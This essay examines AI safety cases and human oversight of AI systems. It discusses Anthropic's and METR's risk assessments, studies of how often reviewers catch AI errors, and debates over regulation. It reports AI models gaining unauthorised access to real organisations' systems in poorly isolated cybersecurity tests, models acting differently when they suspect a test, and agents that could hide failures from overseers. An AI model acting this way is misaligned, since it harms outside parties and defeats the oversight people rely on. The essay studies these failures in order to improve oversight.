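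Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) has the form of a safety case, with numbered claims supporting its conclusion. Anthropic argues from its experience with earlier models and the incentives in training that dangerous goals are unlikely, and adds that its tests found none. It then argues that the model couldn't have undermined those tests, partly because the model was unreliable at complex tasks.

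METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an unredacted version. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. But it considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

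METR was more critical of the argument in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but the report did not establish it, which is why a reader needs to see the argument as well as the rating.

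Anthropic's August 2026 report is 186 pages long. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a detailed commentary, sets out how the company estimates the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that act in ways a reasonable, fully informed person would clearly object to. Anthropic divides the risk into three parts: misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that appears in many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in some. For each part, it considers

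probability of misalignment × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nothing prevents

Oversight mainly affects the last term. The report covers the kind of oversight reasonably well, since much of the argument depends on automated monitoring of logged transcripts. But people read only about one in 2,000 of the transcripts that the monitors flag, so describing the system as "under human oversight" would overstate their role.

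The report is most specific about risks. Anthropic lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or corrupting a later model's training. The list leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy code, which an engineer approving a coding agent's work would see every day. Mowshowitz also objects that ruling out eight dangers does not rule out others, especially when Anthropic wrote the list and designed the safeguards with the same dangers in mind.

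Anthropic is unusually candid about how its case could fail. It acknowledges that it may have misjudged its models' ability to act covertly, and that if it has, many of its other claims fail too. It also discloses mistakes, including one in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored.

The weakest part of the argument is the reasons to expect the oversight to work. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic relies mostly on past experience to conclude that misalignment confined to certain situations would do little harm. He accepts many of the conclusions for current models but doubts that Anthropic would notice a serious problem as reliably as it assumes. He cites a series of cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic did not notice such a problem for months.

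### Tests that were not isolated

In those tests, Claude models had to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards used in its public products to measure what they could do. It wrote in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that this is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Isolation from the internet was therefore a feasibility condition. Anthropic stated this condition in the prompts, which told the models they had no internet access.

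The condition was false because a misconfiguration had left the machines online, and neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that built the tests knew. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. In the most worrying one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database.

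People had time to intervene, since each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the connections beforehand, or watching the logs in real time, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It found the first three incidents only in late July, when a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to search 141,006 runs. That search missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January.

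Neither Anthropic nor METR knew about the January incident when they assessed Opus 4.6 in February and March. METR was still correct that the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident, since this one happened in a test. But a lack of known incidents is weak evidence when nobody has looked carefully for them.

A safety case would have helped prevent this only if somebody had asked for evidence of its assumptions. Otherwise, its author could have written "the test environment has no internet access" in the assumptions column without checking. The evidence would have been easy to get, for example by trying to reach an outside website from each test machine. The equivalent check for the payroll company is to compare the approval log with the list of live changes, because permission settings show only what should happen.

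Isolation is also the wrong assumption for some tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which it was deliberately given internet access. The safety case for that test would have needed a reason other than isolation to expect no harm.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because Claude had repeatedly described the real internet as part of a simulation. In September, after further experiments, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The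 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the report released with that model, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, a change Anthropic attributes to greater uncertainty after the incidents.

### When a model suspects a test

Models now often suspect that they are being tested, and a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently in ordinary work. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic about Opus 4.6 was over whether this awareness might have weakened the results of the alignment assessment. METR thought it might have, and recommended a deeper investigation. Anthropic believes the problem only partly undermines such tests, while Mowshowitz thinks it could undermine them quite a lot, particularly if the model is dangerous.

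The doubt also affects tests that seem to go badly. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how far the results apply to real systems.

For the payroll agent, this affects some evidence more than the rest. The audit in step 2 is fairly safe because it uses changes from the agent's normal work. If the developer had instead measured the error rate on artificial exercises, it would have needed a reason to think the agent was as careful in its normal work as in the exercises. The planted defects in step 4 test the engineers, so the agent's suspicions don't matter there.

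### Paper safety

Critics worry that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already decided. Feakins and colleagues cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead.

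Feakins and colleagues defend safety cases in general but share some of this concern about those for frontier AI. They think developers too often argue that a finished model is safe because they tested it before release and found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers cite not only test results but also the design decisions they made throughout development to reduce the risk, and they keep revising the case until the aircraft is retired. The payroll company could follow their example by working out how many changes its engineers can understand in a day before it decides how many the agent may propose.

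AISI addresses the problem of confirming evidence by requiring developers to look for evidence against their own claims. A developer would have people try to break its safety measures and would look for arguments that the system is unsafe. If the people doing this find nothing, that supports the developer's claim only if they were capable and had a good reason to try hard, so the developer also has to provide evidence of both.

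Outsiders can also challenge the case. METR found a miscounted survey answer that Anthropic had missed, and METR will investigate the four incidents with access to transcripts and staff. Several AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors under a White House accord. But such review is not yet routine. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, could have requested an external review of the August report, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not.

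Another criticism is that nobody has written a complete safety case for the most capable systems. AISI said in 2024 that writing one was not yet possible for models much more advanced than those of the time, because the arguments depended on unsolved research problems and experts disagreed widely about the risks and remedies. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues still knew of no demonstrated case that a company could safely deploy a powerful, possibly misaligned model by relying on technical restrictions and monitoring.

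This is a good reason not to make a strong claim, but the developer should still write the argument, because even an unfinished case for the payroll agent would show that step 4 needs more evidence. If the developer can't supply that evidence, it can make a narrower, true claim, such as "an engineer approves every change, and we don't know how many defects they miss", though few customers would find that reassuring.

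A developer can also state in advance what would make it withdraw the claim, much as the CV-screening record included a trigger for holding rejections. For the payroll agent, it could commit to withdrawing the claim if engineers find fewer than 24 of 40 planted defects in a test, if more than three serious defects appear in live software in a month, or if nobody has audited a new version of the agent. A team that really catches 75% of defects would fail the planted-defect test only about 1% of the time, so a failure would be hard to attribute to chance.

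Companies do sometimes revise their claims. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August report retrospectively raised February's risk rating from very low to low, because the earlier report had overlooked the platforms on which contractors gave feedback on its models. But a company can also change the conditions it sets for itself. Anthropic's previous policy committed it to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did, and the current one does not. Mowshowitz expects that if a model crossed a company's risk threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. The payroll company could put the withdrawal conditions in its contract with the agent's developer, so that the developer could not change them alone.

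## The case against relying on documented oversight

A supervision record, a technical file, a test report and a safety case are useful only if somebody could oversee the system, given enough time, skill and authority. Some critics doubt that many AI systems meet this condition. They argue that documents make unworkable oversight look credible, and that regulators should forbid some oversight claims and even some systems. Other critics think the burden of the paperwork outweighs the protection it provides. They would hold companies responsible for the harm their systems do, and let the companies decide how to prevent it.

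### A safeguard that is easy to see

In *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, Koulu (2020) argues that EU policy relies so heavily on human oversight because lawyers find it an attractive safeguard that is easy to implement and observe. A court can confirm that an official signed a decision much more easily than it can tell whether an algorithm was fair. Koulu warns that oversight may then become "a value in itself", which officials use to justify automation while it fails to protect anyone's rights.

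Koulu is writing about courts and public agencies, where people expect a human decision-maker to use discretion and to hear them out. Suppose an official approves a computer's proposal to refuse a benefit, but has no power to depart from it and never hears from the claimant. The claimant gets neither discretion nor a chance to be heard, yet the file shows a human decision. Koulu also cites a suggestion by the legal scholar Antoinette Rouvroy that the pauses and inefficiencies of court procedure may give judges time to think. An agency that automates a process to save time is likely to remove those pauses first.

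Koulu's argument is conceptual, and she doesn't measure how often oversight becomes an empty shell. But her argument fits Green's finding that oversight policies legitimise flawed systems. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal debate site, raises the same concern about Article 14 of the AI Act, arguing that it presumes "almost superhuman capacities" in the people who must monitor, interpret and stop a system.

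### Blame for the nearest human

Human oversight may protect the company even when it doesn't protect the public. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened.

One of her cases is Air France flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots made serious mistakes and stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. But because of automation, they had had little practice in flying by hand at that altitude, and they had to take over when the airspeed readings were unreliable.

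A supervision record could make this problem worse because it names the person responsible. If the record lists "recruiters defer to the score" as a failure mode, the developer can later say it warned about careless recruiters. The entry is fairer if it also specifies what the developer and the employer will do to prevent the failure, since they control the interface and the workload.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) explains how lawmakers end up putting people in such positions. They notice something an algorithm does badly, add a human who does it well, and assume the combination will have the strengths of both. Crootof and colleagues call this the MABA-MABA trap, after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". But combining people and machines creates new problems, such as confused handovers and misplaced trust. If the CV-screening software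 misreads career gaps, adding a recruiter to catch the mistakes may be a much worse solution than fixing the software.

Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the human and the machine as one system, and to specify the human's role in it. A person might be there to correct errors, take over in an emergency, treat people with dignity, or accept responsibility. These roles need different skills. A recruiter who phones rejected applicants to explain the decision may treat them with dignity without correcting any mistakes, so a developer should not count those calls as error correction.

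### How agents wear out their overseers

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising AI agents makes people worse at supervising them.

Someone using a coding agent wants to finish the software but is also supposed to judge whether each step is safe. As the agent keeps asking for permission and the user keeps giving it, the user stops paying close attention to the requests.

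Users also have too much to read. To judge a step properly, they would have to follow the agent's reasoning, its choice of tools, the instructions it gave them and its exchanges with other parts of the system, all while it produces more. People cope by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers assume that an agent will do what its plan says and that code is correct if it passes automated tests. In the payroll example, the second shortcut would defeat the purpose of the review, because the engineers are there to catch the defects that the tests miss. Some reviewers hand all of the work to AI. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a report by 404 Media that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

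Overseers also lose skills. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails, and she called this an irony of automation. An engineer who rarely writes code may forget how to judge it, and a beginner may never learn how to.

Finally, poor oversight could produce worse agents. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. If tired users approve any work that has a confident, skimmable summary, training will favour such summaries, and users will then have even less reason to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent that can predict what its overseer won't inspect could hide its failures there.

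The evidence for these mechanisms is uneven. Anthropic itself acknowledges approval fatigue. Much of the evidence on lost skills is self-reported or comes from other tasks, such as writing essays, and Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop only as a potential problem. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

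Even so, the argument gives developers another reason to repeat their tests, because a test in the engineers' first month measures them at their best.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and deployers to keep oversight but design it around human limits. Engineers could record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, review related changes together, take enforced breaks, and regularly write code without AI. Nobody who benefits from an approval should give it. If reviewers miss planted errors, the company could retrain them or rotate them to other work. Mitchell and colleagues admit that some of this monitoring amounts to workplace surveillance, and an employer could misuse the results to judge people's performance. A developer could write all these measures into a supervision record as feasibility conditions, so the argument counts against a thin record more than against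 records in general.

### Barring the claim, or not building the system

These criticisms suggest a stricter rule, under which a developer could not claim human oversight if the overseers lacked the time or the understanding to do the job. Time is easier to check than understanding. In the CV-screening example, a full review would take 667 hours and the employer pays for only 113, so the developer could claim human review of 1,350 rejections but would have to say that nobody reviews the rest.

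The developer shouldn't be free to choose how long a review takes, because it could simply declare that 50 seconds is enough. It would need a test showing that recruiters catch an acceptable share of errors at that speed. To check the overseers' understanding, an auditor could question them, as Bodkin and colleagues propose for AI research.

Barring a developer from claiming human oversight makes the developer more honest but doesn't reduce the harm its system does. Some critics therefore want developers not to build certain systems at all, as *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues. Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* gives the main reason, which is that risks to people grow as users cede more control. Its example is an agent that can write and run its own code beyond the developer's limits and so could override all human control.

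Agents that write and run code are already widely used, so a general ban would be very hard to introduce. Narrower bans, such as the one Green proposes on police facial recognition, are more realistic. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) suggests that a bank's directors could prohibit fully automated decisions in critical parts of the business.

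### Would a list of failure modes expose impossible oversight?

Manheim and Homewood would answer these critics by requiring developers to state how their oversight can fail. Such statements could expose cases where oversight is impossible or disguise them, depending on what the developer writes.

Suppose each engineer at the payroll company receives 40 changes a day to review. The developer could write, "Engineers have ten minutes for each change and need about 30 to understand one," and any customer could see that this won't work. The developer could also write, "Reviewers may experience fatigue or misjudge complex changes," which is just as true but might make the developer seem careful. A developer that wants to sell its product will usually prefer the second version, and if something goes wrong, it can say that it disclosed the risk.

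Requiring developers only to list failure modes would probably hide impossible oversight more often than it exposed it. Regulators could make exposure more likely by also requiring figures for the workload and the time each case needs, and by barring the claim of human oversight when those figures show that overseers wouldn't have enough time. Even then, only a test could show whether the overseers understand what they are reviewing.

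### What the paperwork costs

Critics of regulation start with its burden on companies. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She considers the 2026 amendments mostly cosmetic and thinks the EU has only gained time.

When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that developers would spend about €6,000 to €7,000 to make an average high-risk system, worth €170,000, comply with the requirements, and perhaps another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. It expected organisations using the system to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on the time that human oversight takes.

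The study behind these estimates, by Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), put the full cost of the requirements at €29,277 per system, including €4,390 for documents and record-keeping and €7,764 for human oversight. A company without a quality management system might have to spend another €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. This fixed cost is the critics' best evidence, because it weighs most heavily on small firms. But all these figures are forecasts made before lawmakers finalized the Act, and since the high-risk duties still don't apply, nobody can compare them with what companies actually spend.

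The forecasts may greatly understate the cost of the oversight itself. If the CV-screening customer pays its recruiters €32 an hour, 113 hours of review a month costs about €43,000 a year. That is more than five times the Commission's upper estimate and nearly ten times the €4,390 for documentation, a cost the developer can spread over all its customers. Companies therefore have a stronger case against the cost of review than against the cost of documenting it.

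Delay is harder to measure. In a summary of three roundtables with banks and insurers, the Bank of England (2026) reported complaints that data protection assessments slowed AI projects and that differences between national rules raised compliance costs. Some of the firms' caution came from their own risk departments, which wanted to be able to demonstrate compliance comprehensively. The participants are subject to the rules they were describing, and the summary gives no figures.

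### What the financial regulators want

Financial regulators object more to the idea of a person approving every action than to the paperwork. In her June speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, considers it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for every action taken by agents that could book a holiday or refill a fridge. Members of an expert group had raised a similar concern in February, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

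Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, consider it more important to retain overall accountability. According to the Board's draft guidance, "financial institutions and individuals" likewise "retain ultimate accountability" even where machines do most of the monitoring.

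These regulators want accountability in addition to documents, however, so opponents of documentation can't claim their support. In its guidance, a non-binding consultation draft, the Board rejects "tick-the-box" oversight, but it also wants banks to keep an inventory of their AI systems, record who is responsible at each stage, check whether overseers are effective, and investigate staff who approve everything. Breeden thinks agents may require more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability. Reuters' *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* (2026) describes this as a potential shift for the Bank, which for years considered existing rules sufficient.

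### Responsibility for outcomes

A purer version of the idea would drop the documents and rely on liability alone. A bank could supervise its payment agent however it liked, but it would have to repay the customer if the agent sent £5,000 to the wrong account. The bank would then have a reason to buy whatever prevents the most losses for the money, such as human approval of large payments, a spending cap or better software, and no reason to pay a reviewer who approves everything.

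This could work well for the payroll company. Employees notice when their pay is wrong, the loss is easy to calculate, and the company can correct it within days. Lawmakers would still have to decide whether the company or the agent's developer pays. Breeden lists liability for agents' erroneous or fraudulent transactions among the open issues.

It works much less well for recruitment, because the 235 qualified applicants whom the software wrongly rejects each month don't know that they were qualified. Suppose each loses €2,000 on average. The extra 554 hours of careful reading would cost the employer about €17,700 a month in wages and save 97 more applicants from a combined loss of €194,000. The employer has a financial reason to do this only if enough wronged applicants would otherwise win compensation.

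| Wronged applicants who win compensation | Compensation the employer avoids | Cost of the extra review |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | €194,000 | €17,700 |
| 1 in 10 | €19,400 | €17,700 |
| 1 in 100 | €1,940 | €17,700 |

If fewer than about one in eleven affected applicants would win damages, the employer saves money by leaving the mistakes uncorrected. A court could restore the incentive by multiplying the damages, but if only one in 100 would win, it would have to award €200,000 for a loss of €2,000. An applicant who did sue would also need the score, the cut-off and the review logs to prove the claim. Holding employers responsible for outcomes therefore still requires some of the records it was supposed to replace.

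Harm that appears slowly creates a similar difficulty. An analyst may take two years to discover that the software marked down part-time workers. By then, the developer may have replaced the model several times, and the employer may have deleted the logs, which the AI Act requires it to keep for only six months.

Sometimes no single company causes the harm. Breeden worries that trading agents at different firms could respond to the same trigger in the same way and make a market crash worse. Each firm could truthfully say that its trades were too small to matter. Her possible remedies include market-wide limits or kill switches, which regulators would have to design before a crash.

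Compensation is weakest where the harm is permanent. It can't bring back a patient who dies from a wrong dose from an insulin pump, and a small developer may go bankrupt before it pays the family. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, published in November 2026, presents a recommendation from two groups that advise the European Commission that lower-risk uses of AI move faster, but that deployments that are difficult to reverse have stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards. To check those safeguards before the first patient uses the pump, a regulator needs the developer to document them.

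## How often human overseers catch AI errors

The dispute over documentation depends partly on how often people catch an AI system's errors. A description of who reviews the output and how might be enough if reviewers usually catch errors, but it is weak evidence if they often miss errors without realising it, because the people who wrote it may sincerely believe the reviewers are doing well. Recent experiments mostly suggest that reviewers do often miss errors in this way, although the results vary a lot with the task.

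### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

*Looks Fine to Me* provides the most detailed evidence. Its 36 participants each used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, which broke one written requirement but passed the checks. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. Before handing over the code, they could read it, edit it, run their own examples or question the agent.

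Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The rate depended heavily on the defect.

| What the agent got wrong | Defects fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Merged back-to-back classes into one | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Dropped members who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Kept a machine's first status reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
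| Kept the waitlist request listed first, not the earliest one | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The programmers' confidence barely varied, although the share of defects they fixed ranged from 8% to 75%. In 34 of the 43 solutions that still contained a silent defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. An employer who asked them whether their review had worked would usually have been told that it had, even when a defect remained.

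Perceived oversight, the study's name for this self-assessment, was therefore a poor guide to effective oversight, and so was behavioural oversight, the checking that people did. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the compulsory checks. In 23 tasks they did only something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In 40 they tested something relevant to the requirements, and in 35 of those the test produced evidence of the defect. Participants failed to recognise the defect from that evidence in five tasks. They recognised it in the other 30 and fixed it in 26. Two more fixes came about in other ways.

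To find the refund defect, a programmer had to enter a charge and an equal refund, and notice that the balance was not zero. Rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal it. A log would record all three checks as "reviewer ran an additional test", so a developer could truthfully report that reviewers did extra checks in 92% of cases while those reviewers missed most of the defects.

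The 39% average is not an estimate for professional engineers, because the exercises were short, the researchers planted the defects, and most participants rated their Python as intermediate. It also depends on which six defects the researchers chose. The variation between defects is more informative and supports reporting a separate rate for each type of error.

### Other recent experiments

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, lines of code that check whether a function's result is right. Each programmer saw ten short functions with one assertion apiece, and half of the assertions were wrong. The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the wrong ones, no better than chance. They were about equally confident in both cases.

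In signal-detection terms, that is a hit rate of 49% and a false-alarm rate of 26%, or a d′ of about 0.6. The two invented recruiters, Anna and Ben, had a d′ of 1.5. The assertions came from older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A newer model's mistakes might be easier or harder to spot, and it is unlikely to be wrong half the time.

Experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos did somewhat better, catching 44% of planted errors and raising false alarms on 10% of correct ratings, according to *EduPanel* (2026). They noticed bigger errors more often, catching 29% of two-point errors and 41% of three-point errors, but still only 55% of four-point errors.

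*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people who supervise a web-browsing agent. In a first study, 12 employees of a large technology company worked with the agent on several tasks. One was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of the 12 completed attempts, 10 ended with a wrong answer. The most common reason was that the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. This happened six times. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

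The researchers then designed a new interface, with a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve new participants used both versions. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each. They found errors faster with the new interface, but when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the old one. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but the result weakens the case of any developer that offers a clearer display as proof of better oversight.

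Across these four experiments, people missed roughly half of the errors or more. Where the researchers asked people how confident they were, their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed an error. These results fairly strongly support requiring tests, because neither a description of the review nor the reviewers' own opinion would distinguish a team that catches 75% of errors from one that catches 8%.

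### What overseers do in ordinary work

Experiments can't show how people supervise AI when they aren't being observed. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), 17 experienced developers described how they work with coding agents. They said they limited what the agent was allowed to do, planned the task with it, and reviewed the finished code. They rarely watched it run, since most split their work into small tasks that the agent finished quickly. Manheim and Homewood would call much of this supervision "control", because it happens before the agent acts.

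A supervision record that reads "an engineer reads every line" could be accurate and still easily hide differences between reviews. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues would later rely on that developer's knowledge of how the code worked. Another released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that "they looked legit".

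Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and interviews can't measure how many errors people missed. Interviews can still help identify failure modes. For instance, several developers had to review all of the code again whenever the agent fixed one thing, because it might have changed something else. A workload figure that counts each change once would leave out these repeat reviews.

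*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which 12 people with grading experience had 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had marked 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most of them started marking the answers themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. All four groups later concluded that this was inefficient and that they could not finish. One participant explained that the layout looked so much like an ordinary exam that they fell back into old habits.

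Re-marking an answer is a reasonable way to check it because it gives the overseer an independent opinion. But with 15 seconds per answer, the overseer has to choose which answers to re-mark. After thinking about it, the groups in Faas and colleagues' workshops preferred to look at a subset, such as answers with no marks or full marks. One group wanted to focus on cases where the AI had marked too strictly and a student would fail as a result. Faas and colleagues did not measure how many errors people caught with either approach. Their workshops suggest that a developer should say which cases an overseer is supposed to examine, because people told only to "oversee the AI" may do a different job from the one the developer intended.

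A person can catch few errors and still be useful. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a human and a team of AI agents ran three real experiments. The human caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by the lead agent's sub-agents. The agents caught many of the others, usually from code and logs, while the human was better at noticing results that made no scientific sense, often by looking at plots. The human also made mistakes, and once said that nobody had collected any data yet. The lead agent corrected this by checking the files. Three experiments can't establish a general rate, but they suggest that a developer should document which kinds of error it expects the human to catch, and who or what catches the rest.

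### Earlier findings, mostly from medicine

Green concluded in 2022, when coding agents barely existed, that people usually can't oversee algorithms reliably. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the best-known experiment from that period, in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

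Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right, and 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81% to 25% for moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% for very experienced ones. However, the suggestions did not come from a real AI, and 30% of them were wrong, which is an error rate few hospitals would tolerate in a product. The experiment is good evidence that a wrong suggestion can mislead even experts, but it is not a reliable guide to how often this happens in hospitals.

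Later work suggests that experience sometimes protects people better than this. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63% without AI. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each group contributed only 30 such readings. These errors were also false alarms, which readers can inspect and reject, whereas no mark draws attention to an aneurysm that the AI misses.

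Warning people that an AI system is unreliable may not help them much in catching its errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. This is discouraging for the part of the AI Act that relies on making overseers aware of automation bias. The same review describes an AI assistant that improved pathologists' overall performance but misled them on hard cases, where they presumably needed the most help.

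The broadest earlier evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. It combined 106 experiments and found that people and AI together performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. This result doesn't show that overseers catch no errors, although critics of human oversight often cite it.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three meanings of effective oversight: the human can take over when the AI reaches its limits, can detect its errors, or can work with it to get better results than either would alone. The meta-analysis concerns the last and hardest of these. For example, if an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right, and its overseer corrects six of the ten errors but wrongly overturns eight of the 90 correct decisions, the pair gets 88 right. That is two fewer than the AI alone, even though the overseer caught 60% of its errors. A developer that reported only the 60%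 would hide the fact that customers would get better results without the overseer.

### A large trial in which AI and radiologists did well

The best result for people working with AI comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each scan, and it helped them detect suspicious findings.

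Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, and screening without it found 73.8%. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers found between screenings were slightly less common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76 without it), but this difference could be due to chance. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI, according to earlier results summarised in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

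This trial is much stronger evidence than a laboratory study with 12 people, but it did not test oversight directly. Gommers and colleagues compared two whole ways of screening. They did not give radiologists wrong AI outputs to see who would notice, and the main results don't separate cancers that radiologists found because of the AI from those they found in spite of it. If the AI gave a low score to a scan that contained a tumour, and the one radiologist who read it saw nothing, the trial would count a missed cancer, but its results wouldn't show whether the radiologist would have found the tumour without the low score. Screening could have improved because the AI was good, even if radiologists rarely corrected it.

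A developer could therefore cite the trial as evidence that this way of screening finds more cancers, but not that radiologists catch the AI's mistakes. The first claim is probably more valuable to a hospital. A developer with evidence this good about outcomes may not need to say much about how often the human overrules the AI.

### Time

None of these studies varied all the conditions that seem to matter, so explaining their different results involves some guesswork. Time is the most obvious possible explanation. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Part of that difference is the time it takes to make the fix. The researchers did not assign different time limits, so these averages do not show whether, or by how much, extra time would have raised the success rate.

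Participants who fixed a defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who didn't, probably because they were reading or thinking. A developer that measures diligence by counting clicks and keystrokes could therefore penalise its best reviewers. It should instead document how long reviewers spend on each case, using logs rather than the schedule, and how many errors they catch at that pace.

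### Information that does not come from the AI

The programmers who found silent defects mostly did so by creating their own evidence. People did badly when they had only the AI's account of its work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' new interface showed a green tick beside any requirement the agent had logged as met, even if the log was wrong. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, AI-written explanations did not improve judgement overall. Poor explanations led to worse judgements than accurate ones, and made programmers more confident than no explanation did.

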